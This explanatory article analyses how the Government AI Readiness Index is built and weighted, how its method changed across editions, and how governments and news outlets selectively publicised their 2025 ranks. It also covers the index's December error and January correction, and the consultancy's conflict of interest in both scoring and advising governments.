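# How the Government AI Readiness Index is used by governments, international bodies, researchers and the press

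## What the index measures and how a country gets its rank

The Government AI Readiness Index ranks national governments by how well prepared they are to use artificial intelligence (AI). Oxford Insights, a British consultancy led by Richard Stirling, published the first edition in 2017 and the eighth in December 2025. This composite index combines many separate measurements, called indicators, into a single score for each country, such as whether it has published a national AI strategy and how many of its households have internet access. In recent editions the score runs from 0 to 100. A country's rank is its place among all the countries scored, so it can change even when the country's own score does not, because other countries' scores have changed or more countries have been added.

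With the first edition, the firm wanted to find out how well placed governments were to benefit from AI in their own operations and in public services, according to *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (Miller and Stirling, 2019). That edition used nine indicators and scored only the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public funder of research in poorer countries, then commissioned the 2019 edition, which expanded the ranking to 194 governments, and supported the 2020 edition.

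Oxford Insights is a business that sells strategy, delivery and evaluation services, mostly to the public sector, although UCLA's *Data Critique*, a web page about the 2024 dataset, describes it as a research institution. Its case studies include work for Bulgaria's Ministry of e-Government, for several British departments and, together with the United Nations Development Programme, for the government of Kenya, which wanted to build AI skills among its officials. All three countries appear in the ranking. In October 2026, the firm's press release *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework* (2026) also proposed a sister index for cities, based on a study of Abu Dhabi. The firm therefore has a commercial reason to want governments to care about their ranks. This does not show that clients score better than they should, and in the older editions the firm had little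 room to favour anyone, since almost all the data came from outside.

### From indicators to a total

*Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) is the edition that best shows how the index works, because it includes every step. It sorts 39 indicators into ten themes, called dimensions, such as "digital capacity" and "data availability". It then groups the dimensions into three pillars: Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure.

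They first put every indicator on a common scale from 0 to 100:

indicator score = 100 × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Here x is the country's value. The minimum is usually zero, and the maximum is the best value any country achieved or the highest value possible. For counts in which a few countries have far more than the rest, such as supercomputers or AI start-ups worth more than a billion dollars ("unicorns"), the index takes the logarithm of 1 + x beforehand, which shrinks the leaders' advantage. It then averages the indicators in each dimension, the dimensions in each pillar, and finally the three pillars.

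Hankins and colleagues describe the index as equally weighted. The weights are equal at each level, but individual indicators account for very different shares of the total score because some dimensions contain five indicators and one contains only one. That single indicator, whether a country has a national AI strategy, makes up one of the four dimensions in the Government pillar, so it determines 1/4 × 1/3 of the total, or 8.3 points out of 100. The number of AI unicorns (billion-dollar AI companies) is one of five indicators in its dimension, and its pillar has three dimensions, so it determines 1/5 × 1/3 × 1/3 of the total, or 2.2 points. Under the 2023 weighting, publishing a strategy could therefore add nearly four times as many points to a country's score as having the most AI unicorns in the world.

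The strategy indicator was also one of only two that Oxford Insights researched itself in 2023, along with whether the country had a national framework for AI ethics. The remaining 37 came from existing datasets: the UN's survey of online government services, the World Bank's governance indicators, figures from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, and commercial sources such as CB Insights and GitHub. Some of these record perceptions, and several are composite indices, so a good part of the total score is an average of existing averages. This can lead to double counting. Miller and Stirling acknowledged one case in 2019, when the UN's measure of online services entered the score both on its own and as part of a broader UN index, though they judged that the effect on the ranking was small.

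Some countries lack data for some indicators. In 2023 Oxford Insights ranked only countries with data for more than half of the indicators, and generally filled the remaining gaps with the average for countries in the same region and income group. This allows small states with incomplete data to be ranked. The number of Pacific countries in the ranking rose from eight to eleven that year, and Hankins and colleagues note that a considerable part of the newcomers' scores consists of such estimates. A small island's rank may therefore reflect the typical scores of similar countries in its region as much as what its own government has done.

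### The 2025 edition

For 2025 the firm changed both what the index measures and how it is structured. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) assess how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, which brings in schools, hospitals, industry and the management of AI's harms. They give three reasons for the change: public services are only one way AI can benefit people, governments also have to deal with the damage AI does, and governments were already looking to the index for broad recommendations. The new edition covers 195 countries and uses 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars.

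Iida and colleagues publish each country's score in all six pillars, but not the weights used to combine them into a total. The weights are not equal, since Kazakhstan's six scores have a simple average of 59.56 but its published total is 56.70, which put it 58th. The weights in the table below are inferred from the published totals.

| Pillar | What it covers | Kazakhstan's score | Weight | Points |
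|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | national vision for AI, resources, international cooperation | 88.00 | 10% | 8.80 |
| AI Infrastructure | computing power, technical networks, data | 53.88 | 25% | 13.47 |
| Governance | principles, rules and compliance | 64.63 | 15% | 9.69 |
| Public Sector Adoption | testing and use of AI in government, online services | 73.59 | 15% | 11.04 |
| Development and Diffusion | AI industry, skills, spread through the economy | 39.85 | 25% | 9.96 |
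| Resilience | handling of social, economic and security risks | 37.38 | 10% | 3.74 |
| Total | | | 100% | 56.70 |

The same weights reproduce, to within a hundredth of a point, fourteen of the sixteen country totals that Iida and colleagues quote in their regional chapters. The exceptions are Australia and New Zealand, whose quoted totals are probably wrong. Australia's is 73.11, which is lower than Canada's 74.66, although Australia ranks 9th and Canada 12th. The weights give Australia 75.73, which fits its rank. The two quoted totals may come from the December 2025 version of the index, which Oxford Insights replaced in January 2026 because its scores were wrong. Cruz (2025) reported in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* that China ranked 6th and the Philippines 49th in that version. In the corrected table, they rank 8th and 43rd.

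Half of the total score comes from AI Infrastructure and from Development and Diffusion. Ministries can do little within a year or two to increase computing capacity, the supply of skilled people or the maturity of the AI industry. Kazakhstan scores poorly on Development and Diffusion and well on Policy Capacity, which has a low weight, so its total is lower than the unweighted average of its scores.

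Policy Capacity affects the ranking more than its 10% weight suggests, because countries' scores in it vary so widely. Egypt scores 100 and Morocco 23. That gap accounts for 7.7 points of the total, almost half of the 16 that separate Egypt (52nd) from Morocco (86th). The two are level on infrastructure, and Morocco is ahead on Governance, with 78.75 against 67.50. If Morocco had full marks in Policy Capacity and nothing else changed, it would rise to about 71st. The same change would move Switzerland, which has 39 points in this pillar, from 26th to 14th.

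This pillar gives credit for funding and international cooperation as well as for a stated vision. Only Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom score 100, while the United States, which ranks first overall, scores 92.50. Egypt published a new AI strategy in 2025, but its score may also reflect funding and cooperation. Eleven countries score exactly 15.50 and eight score exactly 23.00, as one would expect if a few graded checks on published policy made up most of the pillar. A high score is best read as a sign that a government has declared and organised an AI policy, not that it has carried it out.

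Small differences decide the order near the top of the ranking. When scores are calculated with the recovered weights, Norway (10th), Denmark (11th) and Canada (12th) are within 0.2 points of one another, so a minor revision to one indicator could change their order.

### Comparing one edition with another

Governments and newspapers mostly want to know whether a country has risen or fallen in the ranking, which is hard to tell because the index's method has changed between editions. The Tashkent Times reported that the 2024 edition covered 188 countries and used 40 indicators. Those figures were close to the previous year's, but the changes between other editions were much larger.

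| Edition | Governments ranked | Indicators | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OECD members only | 9 | three clusters |
| 2019 | 194 | 11 | four clusters, every indicator equal |
| 2023 | 193 | 39 | three pillars, averaged equally |
| 2024 | 188 | 40 | three pillars, averaged equally |
| 2025 | 195 | 69 | six pillars, unequal weights |

Singapore ranked first in 2019 but fell out of the top five in 2020, when Oxford Insights changed the method. Because the two editions measured different things, it is impossible to tell from the ranks whether Singapore's government had become less ready. The same problem affects comparisons between 2024 and 2025, when the question, the indicators and the weights all changed. China rose from 23rd to 8th, Spain from 31st to 13th and Jamaica from 122nd to 99th. Some of this movement may well be real, since Jamaica had published a national AI strategy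 and Spain had launched an AI safety regulator, but the ranks can't be used to work out how much. A fair test would score the 2024 data by the 2025 method, or the other way round.

The index's makers have themselves urged some caution. Hankins and colleagues wrote that they could not always trace a change in an indicator's score to a particular policy or event, because the index is broad and complex. Their edition had replaced only four indicators, and the warning applies more strongly to the 2025 edition. Miller and Stirling warned that the index misses much of what happens on the ground. They gave the example of Ghana, whose low score did not reflect Google's decision to open an AI research centre there.

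In practice, Oxford Insights has been less careful about comparing editions, and press officers who announce a country's rise in the ranking are following its example. In the edition that overhauled the 2017 method, Miller and Stirling also recommended using the index to track a government's progress over time. Iida and colleagues report climbs since 2024 as progress, and say China's reflects a "growing evidence base", without separating the effect of the new method.

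At the end of October 2026, Oxford Insights still listed the 2025 edition as current and was inviting governments to send evidence of their work on AI. Iida and colleagues have said they will refine their approach again in 2026, so the next ranks may not be comparable with those from 2025 either.

### China's rank

The index's makers trust China's rank less than any other country's. China came 20th in 2019, but Miller and Stirling wrote that they would have expected it at or very near the top. It ranked lower partly because it was missing from the index of open government data they had used, and a missing value counted as zero in that edition.

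Iida and colleagues repeat the caveat for 2025, for different reasons. They think China's 8th place probably understates its capabilities, because its government discloses little about its initiatives, outsiders have limited access to data on where AI is used, and Chinese technology is largely separate from Western platforms and standards. They add that the gap with the United States is "almost certainly narrower than the rankings suggest".

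The problem may lie in the Public Sector Adoption pillar, where China has 49.02 points, below the world average of 54 and far below Bangladesh's 82.78. China has more than 74 points in each of the other five pillars and is second only to the United States in Development and Diffusion. Researchers abroad probably could not see how the Chinese state uses AI, since it is hard to believe that it uses AI less than the average government. If China had Singapore's 92.50 in Public Sector Adoption, its total would rise from about 76.3 to 82.8, which would put it ahead of France in second place but still more than five points behind the United States. Iida and colleagues leave the score unchanged and put the correction in the text, where anyone who copies only the ranking table will miss it. They attach no such note to other secretive governments, whose scores are presumably too low for the same reason.

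## How governments and the press publicise the rankings

Oxford Insights published the 2025 edition in December 2025. Uzbekistan's ministry announced its country's rank on 22 December, Ukraine's on 23 December and Kazakhstan's on 24 December. Egypt followed on 10 January 2026 and Cambodia on 16 January. All five reported that they had risen in the ranking. Chatham House (2023), a British policy institute, had observed that many states had made rising in AI rankings a matter of policy, and warned that such indexes are an imperfect scorecard. The December ranking contained errors, and Oxford Insights replaced it in January.

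### From the ministry to the headline

Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development reported that the country had risen from 76th to 60th and now led Central Asia. The Astana Times based its article *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally* mainly on the ministry's account. The next day, The Times of Central Asia ran the claim of regional leadership as its headline, *Kazakhstan Becomes Regional Leader in AI Readiness* (2025).

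Some coverage contained errors. The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness* gives Public Sector Adoption, at 73.59 points, as the country's strongest category. Kazakhstan scored higher for Policy Capacity, at 88.00, according to the full list of pillar scores that Usmanova (2025) published in *Kazakhstan advances in Government AI Readiness Index 2025*.

The Astana Times and The Diplomatic Insight also say that Oxford Insights praised Kazakhstan's high internet use and mature online services. In the January report, Iida and colleagues mention the country's new supercomputer and its plan to train a million people in AI skills, but they do not praise its internet use or online services. The praise may come from the withdrawn December text or from the ministry's own reading of the scores.

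Egypt's announcement spread further. The communications ministry issued it on a Saturday, and Cairo Governorate published it on the capital's official website the next day as *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2026). On the Monday, Moyo's *Egypt tops Africa in AI readiness as strategy turns to action* (2026) repeated the ministry's figures for an African trade audience. Some of its sentences appear almost word for word in Nigeria Communications Week's *Nigeria, Others Lag Behind as Egypt Tops Africa in AI Readiness*, which presents the result as a failure for Nigeria. Two weeks later, the Russia-based broadcaster TV BRICS also ran the story, as *Egypt ranks first in Africa in government AI readiness index* (2026).

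### Choosing the most flattering figure

Egypt and Kazakhstan rank 51st and 60th in the world, and their claims to first place are for Africa and Central Asia respectively. Both claims are true, but the index uses neither area as a region. Oxford Insights groups Egypt with the Middle East and North Africa, where it came fourth in the December ranking, and Kazakhstan with South and Central Asia, where it came third behind India and Türkiye.

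Uzbekistan ranked 70th in the 2024 edition, ahead of Kazakhstan, and the Tashkent Times reported that it had become the top country in Central Asia. A year later, Kazakhstan had overtaken it. The Government of Uzbekistan's official statement, *Uzbekistan has risen 25 places in two years in the AI Readiness* (2025), omits the regional comparison and counts from 2023, when the country was 87th. It rose only eight places in the latest year, to 62nd.

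Governments can also publicise a single strong pillar, as Egypt's ministry did with its perfect score for Policy Capacity. That pillar, which mostly records what governments have declared and organised, also puts Egypt first in Africa. In the corrected table, South Africa scores 43 for Policy Capacity. If Egypt had the same score, its total would fall from about 59.1 to 53.4, just below South Africa's 53.9. South Africa is ahead on infrastructure, governance and the use of AI in the public sector.

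In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation gave figures of 99.63% for the digitalisation of government services and 92.25% for the alignment of Ukraine's laws with international standards. Both are higher than any of the country's pillar scores in the corrected table, so they are probably scores for smaller components of the index. The 99.63% is a score out of 100, although most readers would take it to mean that 99.63% of services are online.

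The ministry called this a "record level". Digital State UA's *Ukraine Rises 14 Places in the Global AI Ranking*, on another government site, uses the more cautious "one of the highest levels". Odessa Journal's *+14 spots in a year* adds that Ukraine surpasses the United States and the United Kingdom on certain indicators. This also holds for whole pillars, as Ukraine scores higher than the United States on Governance (83.00 to 82.50) and higher than the United Kingdom on Public Sector Adoption (80.24 to 68.93).

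Kazakhstan had used component scores before, when its overall rank was in the seventies. The digital minister told a government session that the country had "high capabilities" in digital capacity (76%) and data availability (74%), according to *Kazakhstan's readiness to introduce AI into economic structures is assessed as high*, published by the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan.

Governments most often publicise the number of places they have climbed. Egypt's ministry reported a rise of 14 places, from 65th to 51st, although the country's score had gone up by only 1.9 points, from 55.6 to 57.5. Cambodia rose 27 places, from 145th to 118th. In *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index*, Chea (2026) reported for the state news agency that the country's telecommunications ministry called this "remarkable progress". The ministry credited the government's commitment to infrastructure, skills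 and regulation, and predicted a better rank once it launches a national data centre and a Khmer language model. Several of the achievements the ministry listed were still drafts, including the national AI strategy.

Egypt's ministry also said that the country had risen to third in the Arab world from seventh the year before. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* puts it fourth in the wider region, up from seventh. The two accounts cannot both be right. Israel ranked above Egypt in both years, so seventh in the wider region would have been sixth among Arab countries. The ministry seems to have compared Egypt's new Arab rank with its previous regional rank, which overstates the rise by one place.

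### Critical coverage

Press coverage of the same figures can also embarrass a government. In the Philippines, Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) presented the country's rise to 49th as a sign of growing confidence in its AI policy. Cruz also reported the rise, but led with low scores for infrastructure and resilience and asked local experts what the rank left out. Reynaldo Lugtu, a digital consultant, said that in remote provinces and small firms AI exists "in press releases and pilot projects more than in daily life". He wanted the government to improve rural connectivity, while others called for data centres and protection against job losses.

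This coverage is more useful than a bare rank, but it describes the pillars no more carefully than the ministries do. The Philippines scored 56.62 for resilience, against a world average of about 48. Dominic Ligot of the Philippine AI Business Association named public sector adoption as one of the country's two biggest weaknesses, but its score there was also well above average, at 69.17 against 54. Its lowest score, 42.46, was for Development and Diffusion, which covers the AI industry and skills.

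Belarusian independent media used the regional comparison to show how poorly their country ranked. Nasha Niva's *Worst in Europe. Belarus among outsiders in the global AI ranking* puts Belarus 121st, between Cabo Verde and Trinidad and Tobago, and contrasts it with Ukraine, which was in Eastern Europe's top ten. The headline was accurate both before and after the correction. Nigeria Communications Week had less reason to say that Nigeria lagged behind, since the corrected table ranks the country 70th, fourth in Sub-Saharan Africa and ahead of Morocco, Tunisia and Algeria.

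### The December error and the January correction

The January report states on an opening page that it supersedes the December one, and adds in a footnote to the ranking table that the earlier publication "included incorrect scores and rankings" and that the new data are "updated, validated". Oxford Insights appears not to have explained publicly what went wrong. It had previously reissued the 2023 report two weeks after first publishing it, with what Hankins and colleagues called minor corrections.

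The December ranks in this table come from announcements and news stories published at the time, including AKIpress's *Kyrgyzstan ranks 116th in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2026).

| Country | December 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | 57 | 45 | up 12 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 | up 6 |
| South Korea | 8 | 5 | up 3 |
| Kazakhstan | 60 | 58 | up 2 |
| Egypt | 51 | 52 | down 1 |
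| Ukraine | 40 | 41 | down 1 |
| China | 6 | 8 | down 2 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 116 | 119 | down 3 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 46 | down 4 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 | down 5 |

Uzbekistan, Cambodia and Belarus kept their places. The United Kingdom, which Nasha Niva had listed ahead of France, is now behind it in third.

The published scores give some idea of where the error lay. The weights inferred from the January table also reproduce the December totals for Kazakhstan (55.87) and the Philippines (57.76) to the hundredth of a point, so Oxford Insights changed some pillar scores but not how it combined them. Both countries' scores for Policy Capacity and Public Sector Adoption are the same in the two versions, but their scores for AI Infrastructure, Development and Diffusion, and Resilience differ.

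The Philippines' Governance score also rose by exactly 12.50 points, from 70.84 to 83.34, while Kazakhstan's stayed the same. Such a round increase looks like the correction of one graded item that the firm had missed or marked wrongly. The increase accounts for about two-thirds of the Philippines' total gain.

Egypt and China both gained points in the correction but lost places because other countries gained more. Egypt's total rose by about 1.6 points, nearly as much as the increase its ministry had reported for the whole year. It still fell behind Bahrain and lost third place in the Arab world, but it kept first place in Africa.

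No government or news outlet seems to have told its readers that the ranking had been wrong. Kazakhstan's ministry came closest. According to Eurasianet's *Government report highlights artificial intelligence gains in Kazakhstan* (2026), the ministry's later report on AI gives the corrected rank of 58th but still calls this a 16-place improvement, although a rise from 76th to 58th would be 18 places. The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* also gives 58th, without mentioning that the newspaper had previously reported 60th. The Times of Central Asia's page still listed 60th in November 2026.

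Oxford Insights also left an outdated figure in its January report, where it describes the Philippines as "rising seven places". That was correct for the country's December rank, but in the January ranking it rose 13 places, from 56th in 2024 to 43rd.

By February a new error had appeared. The International Science Council (2026), a global body of scientific organisations, reported that Egypt ranked 41st out of 188 countries and third in the Middle East and North Africa. Egypt was not 41st in either version, and 188 is the number of countries in the previous edition.

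### How much of a climb a government can claim

The correction shows roughly how far a rank can move when nothing in the country has changed. Viet Nam rose 12 places and the Philippines six only because Oxford Insights fixed its data. Uzbekistan's rise of eight places in the latest year is within that range, and the 14 places claimed by Egypt and Ukraine are not far outside it.

The change of method between the 2024 and 2025 editions is a bigger problem, because it obscures how much of a country's rise its government earned. The 2023 edition offers a limited comparison, because its method was close to that of 2024. Kazakhstan fell from 72nd to 76th between those two editions, then rose to 58th in 2025, when the questions and weights changed. Some of that rise may reflect real progress, since Kazakhstan launched a supercomputer in 2025 and infrastructure makes up a quarter of the total, but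 the ministry's figure of 16 places can't be taken as a measure of one year's work.

Uzbekistan has a better claim to credit for the earlier part of its climb. It rose 17 of its 25 places between 2023 and 2024, and the Tashkent Times reported that it formalised its AI strategy in 2024. A strategy was worth up to 8.3 points out of 100 under the 2023 weighting, so the government probably caused much of that rise. But publishing a strategy is a smaller achievement than the "effectiveness of reforms" that the government's statement gives as the cause.

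A higher score is no more reliable than a higher rank as evidence of progress. Middle East AI News took Egypt's higher score as a sign of sustained progress, and noted that only four countries in its regional top ten had raised their scores since 2024. The governments of the other six are unlikely to have become less ready for AI in a single year. The new method probably lowered their scores, which would also have helped Egypt rise 14 places while gaining less than two points.

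The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example. When the 2024 edition came out, Al Khawaldeh (2025), in *UAE government ranks 13th globally and first in MENA on AI readiness*, celebrated the country's lead in the Middle East and North Africa and its climb of six places. The headline put it 13th, but the article put it 12th. In the corrected 2025 table it is 19th, behind Saudi Arabia and Israel. Yet it has the second-highest score in the world for Public Sector Adoption, 97.27, and the earlier editions were meant to measure the use of AI in public services. It fell partly because of its score of 43.15 on Resilience, a pillar that did not exist in 2024. There is little reason to blame the Emirati government for this fall, and so little reason to credit Kazakhstan's and Egypt's governments for their climbs between the same editions.

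## How the index enters national AI strategies, and how governments try to raise their scores

Governments use the index to plan AI policy as well as to publicise it. Some cite their rank to describe where the country stands, and some check the component scores for weaknesses. Uzbekistan has adopted a rank target, a written commitment to reach a certain rank by a set date.

In a progress report that Eurasianet covered in February 2026, Kazakhstan's AI ministry cited the country's 58th place in the index and acknowledged a "mid-tier" standing in the world. The ministry used the rank to describe the country's position, which does not commit anyone to action.

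Kazakhstan has also used the index to diagnose its AI readiness, though selectively. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, the government was considering its Concept for the development of AI, a national policy document, at the session where the digital minister quoted the country's scores for digital capacity and data availability. Both components were strengths. Planners would learn more from the weak areas, which in the 2025 edition are Resilience (37.38) and Development and Diffusion (39.85).

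### Uzbekistan's target of 50th place

*On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution signed by the President of Uzbekistan on 14 October 2024, commits the country to a place in the top 50 of the Government AI Readiness Index by 2030. The starting point is 87th, Uzbekistan's rank in the 2023 edition, and there are two intermediate targets.

| Deadline | Rank target | First edition to meet it |
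|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 75th | 2024 (70th) |
| 2028 | 65th | 2025 (62nd) |
| 2030 | 50th | not yet met |

The resolution makes the Minister of Digital Technologies "personally accountable" for carrying out the strategy, and the rank is one of the results the ministry has to deliver. Task 20 of the action plan for 2024 to 2026 is to improve the country's position in international AI rankings, while other parts of the plan deal with computing, laws and training. For task 20, a state AI centre and a research institute were to engage international experts to analyse the situation by May 2025, then send proposals to the Cabinet of Ministers by September.

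The target still matters to the government. Officials briefed the president on AI in August 2026. The official account, *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (President of Uzbekistan, 2026), opens with the 25-place rise and the goal of reaching the top 50.

The change in the index's method makes meeting the early targets weaker evidence of progress. Uzbekistan passed its 2028 target in the first edition to use the new method, and there is no way to tell whether it would have passed under the method in force when the president signed the resolution.

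Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation wants the country to be among the top three in the world for AI adoption in the public sector, and Digital State UA gives 2030 as the deadline for a top-three place in "AI implementation". Both mention the goal in announcements about the index, but neither names a ranking for measuring it. Ukraine is 27th in the corrected 2025 table for Public Sector Adoption, the index's closest measure.

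### How a strategy becomes a higher rank

The index gives points for publishing a strategy, so a government that publishes one can expect its score to rise. It can then present the rise as proof that the strategy is working.

Uzbekistan's president approved the country's AI strategy in October 2024. That year's index ranked Uzbekistan 70th, with 53.45 points. Its method was close to the one that gave a strategy up to 8.3 points. Qalampir.uz's *Uzbekistan surges in AI readiness rankings, claims top spot in Central Asia* attributed the country's rise to the strategy. In a 2025 speech, the president said that the strategy had been approved and a specialised AI centre created, and that "as a result" the country had risen 17 places. Uzbekistan's entry in the OECD's database of AI policies also cites the rise as a sign of "significant progress in AI development and readiness".

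The timetable makes it very unlikely that carrying out the strategy caused the rise. The resolution scheduled only preparatory steps for 2024: an inventory of electronic services, a list of priority projects, proposals, a draft legal document for the new centre, and partnerships with foreign universities and companies. The computing cluster, the laboratories and the ethical rules were due later, so the strategy could have contributed little to the rise except by existing. Some of the rise may have come from earlier work, because Uzbekistan had been running AI courses and pilot projects since a first resolution in 2021.

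Uzbekistan was one of five lower-middle-income countries that the 2024 edition singled out for formalising their AI strategies that year, the Tashkent Times reported. The others were Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and Zambia. The corrected 2025 table allows an early comparison of policy and practice in the five countries.

| Country | Rank in 2025 | Policy Capacity | Public Sector Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
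| Uzbekistan | 62 | 80.50 | 64.42 |
| Nigeria | 70 | 80.50 | 47.46 |
| Ghana | 78 | 53.50 | 53.35 |
| Sri Lanka | 80 | 72.50 | 43.99 |
| Zambia | 82 | 53.50 | 53.49 |

Uzbekistan is well ahead of the other four on Public Sector Adoption. Nigeria has the same score as Uzbekistan for Policy Capacity but is 17 points behind it on adoption. A high policy score is therefore a poor guide to how much a government uses AI. These figures don't show that the strategies have failed, since a year is not long for a strategy to change how ministries work.

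Tajikistan adopted Central Asia's first national AI strategy in September 2022, as Kun.uz noted in *Uzbekistan ranks lowest in Central Asia in Global AI Readiness Index* (2024). In the 2025 edition of the Government AI Readiness Index, it scores 54 points for Policy Capacity but only 20.68 for AI Infrastructure, and ranks 130th. The Kun.uz article covered a different ranking, which placed Uzbekistan and Tajikistan joint 123rd a month after Uzbekistan approved its own strategy.

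### Telling real improvement from better paperwork

Governments get credit in the index as soon as they publish a strategy, before anyone can know whether they will act on it. Publishing one can still help by giving officials a budget and deadlines. Uzbekistan's strategy came with an interest-free loan of $50 million for AI development.

One way to separate the two is to see where a country's points come from. Uzbekistan's best scores in the 2025 edition are for Policy Capacity and Governance, the pillars that depend most on policies, principles and rules, as UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index* also reported. Its Governance score of 79.13 is higher than Singapore's or Canada's. If Uzbekistan had neighbouring Kyrgyzstan's scores in these two pillars, its total would fall from about 56.1 to 42.4 and its rank to 87th, a drop that indicates how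 much of its position depends on written policies and rules. Uzbekistan also ranked 87th in 2023, but this is a coincidence because the methods differ.

By the same arithmetic, Uzbekistan probably won't reach the top 50 through documents alone. Chile, in 50th place, has about 59.3 points, 3.2 more than Uzbekistan. Full marks for Policy Capacity would add just under two points to Uzbekistan's overall score and move it up to 57th. The remaining points would have to come from other areas, for example from a rise of about five points in its AI Infrastructure score. Even then, Uzbekistan would reach the top 50 only if the scores of the countries above it did not rise.

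Some of that work is under way in Uzbekistan, which launched a supercomputer in July 2026 that ranked 321st in the world and was running at 90% of its capacity a month later, according to the country's president. Officials have proposed spending another $70 million to expand it. A heavily used supercomputer is much better evidence of readiness than a strategy that promises to build one, whether or not the index measures it.

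The strategy's other targets could also show whether AI is reaching the public. One is for AI-based services to make up 1% of those on the government's online portal in 2026 and 10% by 2030. But government bodies would do most of the counting, and some of the published figures are hard to interpret. The strategy aimed for 20 AI companies in IT Park, the state's technology zone, by 2026, and officials now expect 300 this year. The gap suggests that the target was far too low or that the definition of an AI company has widened. This is a good reason to include a measure from outside the government, even one as imperfect as the index.

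Boston Consulting Group also found a gap between strategy and practice in cities. Some cities with sophisticated AI strategies were slow to turn them into working services, while others with more modest foundations had managed it (Andrews, 2026, *AI readiness fails to guarantee city delivery*). For national governments, comparable evidence of progress in practice would be services in regular use, along with higher index scores outside the policy pillars under an unchanged method.

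### Evidence submission

Governments can also try to raise their scores by sending Oxford Insights evidence of their work. Iida and colleagues end the 2025 report by inviting countries to do this for the 2026 edition. The firm's home page, *We make technology work for the public good*, links to a submissions page and to an article of 4 August 2026 that explains the invitation. The firm says it wants submissions because an index can measure only what its compilers can see.

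Researchers working from Britain can miss a policy that exists only in the local language, or a system that a ministry uses but has never announced. China's low score for Public Sector Adoption is probably an example. Governments could correct such errors by providing evidence, and the countries that get the least press coverage in English might benefit most.

Governments with the most staff are likely to benefit more from an invitation to submit documents, because somebody has to learn what the index counts, collect the documents from different ministries and send them in. Uzbekistan has assigned two institutions to improve its position in rankings. Eighteen countries, including South Sudan, Yemen, Niger and Tuvalu, score zero for Policy Capacity in the 2025 edition, and few of them can spare officials for this work. If their scores are too low because nobody has documented their policies,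 the invitation may leave them further behind.

Governments also have an incentive to send evidence of their successes and leave out abandoned projects. Submissions will therefore tend to raise scores, but only for the countries that take part. A country could rise in the 2026 edition because it accepted the invitation to submit evidence and another country did not. Oxford Insights could show this effect by publishing the submissions and marking which scores they changed.

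### Scoring governments and advising them

Oxford Insights scores governments and also sells them advice. The clearest overlap is in Uzbekistan. Gov.uz's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026), a government news item of 24 April, credits the rise to "cooperation with Oxford Insights" that began in 2024. The firm and the government reviewed the results, which included strategic documents on the use of AI in the public sector, ethical frameworks, procurement mechanisms and approaches to regulation. They also discussed opening a local Oxford Insights office.

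Policies and ethical frameworks are the kind of material that earns points under Policy Capacity and Governance, so the firm has helped a government produce the kind of material it also scores. The cooperation included an assessment of the country's AI potential, followed by recommendations. This closely resembles task 20 in Uzbekistan's action plan, although Gov.uz does not connect the two. Two of the priorities for the next phase, infrastructure and human capital, match areas where the country scores badly in the index.

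None of this shows that Oxford Insights gave Uzbekistan points it had not earned. Any researcher applying the same criteria would count a published framework, whoever helped to write it, and Kazakhstan scores higher than Uzbekistan for Policy Capacity. Gov.uz lists neither a fee nor a payer, so a donor may have funded the work. The conflict of interest exists even if every score is right. A government that has promised its president a place in the top 50 has an obvious reason to hire the people who decide what counts towards the score, and a firm that earns money from advising governments benefits when they make such promises.

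The firm is open about advising governments. In a note at the front of the 2025 report, its chief executive calls it "a privilege" to have helped many governments work out how AI might serve their priorities, but does not name them. The project in Kenya with the United Nations Development Programme raises less concern than the one in Uzbekistan, because it involved training officials rather than drafting policy, which is closer to what the index counts. Kenya ranks 68th overall and 18th for Resilience, and there is no evidence that the project affected either result.

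A similar question arises for the City AI Readiness Index, which Oxford Insights has proposed on the basis of its Abu Dhabi study. If Abu Dhabi paid for that study, the first city assessed was also a customer of the firm that would rank it.

The index has some safeguards. Oxford Insights lets anyone download the full 2025 dataset, so outsiders can look for odd scores. Iida and colleagues also list an advisory council of six people from universities, research bodies, the World Bank and national AI programmes. But council member Anir Chowdhury advises Bangladesh's AI transformation programme, and fellow member Laurence Liew is a director at Singapore's national programme, AI Singapore. Both may give good advice on what to measure, but neither is an independent check on his own country's score. Naming the firm's government clients beside their ranks would be a more direct safeguard and would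 take little effort.

### Evidence from other rankings

The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons argue that rankings and grades put social pressure on governments. Governments care about their reputations, and a public comparison gives voters, donors and other states grounds to press them. In *Politics by Number* (2015), they examined the United States' annual reports on human trafficking, which grade other countries' efforts to stop it, and found that countries covered by the reports were more likely to make trafficking a crime.

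That is good evidence that grading governments can change the law. Passing a law, like publishing an AI strategy, is also easy for an outside assessor to see. ESCR-Net, an international network of human rights groups, has recorded the worry that governments might prefer "shortcut" policy changes that raise a score but do little for people.

In 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries by their business regulations, after investigators found that staff had improperly altered data for several countries, including China. An outside panel reviewing the ranking's method that year also told the Bank to stop selling governments advice on how to improve their scores. There is no sign that Oxford Insights has altered data to please anyone, but the panel's objection applies to any organisation that both scores governments and advises them on the same subject.

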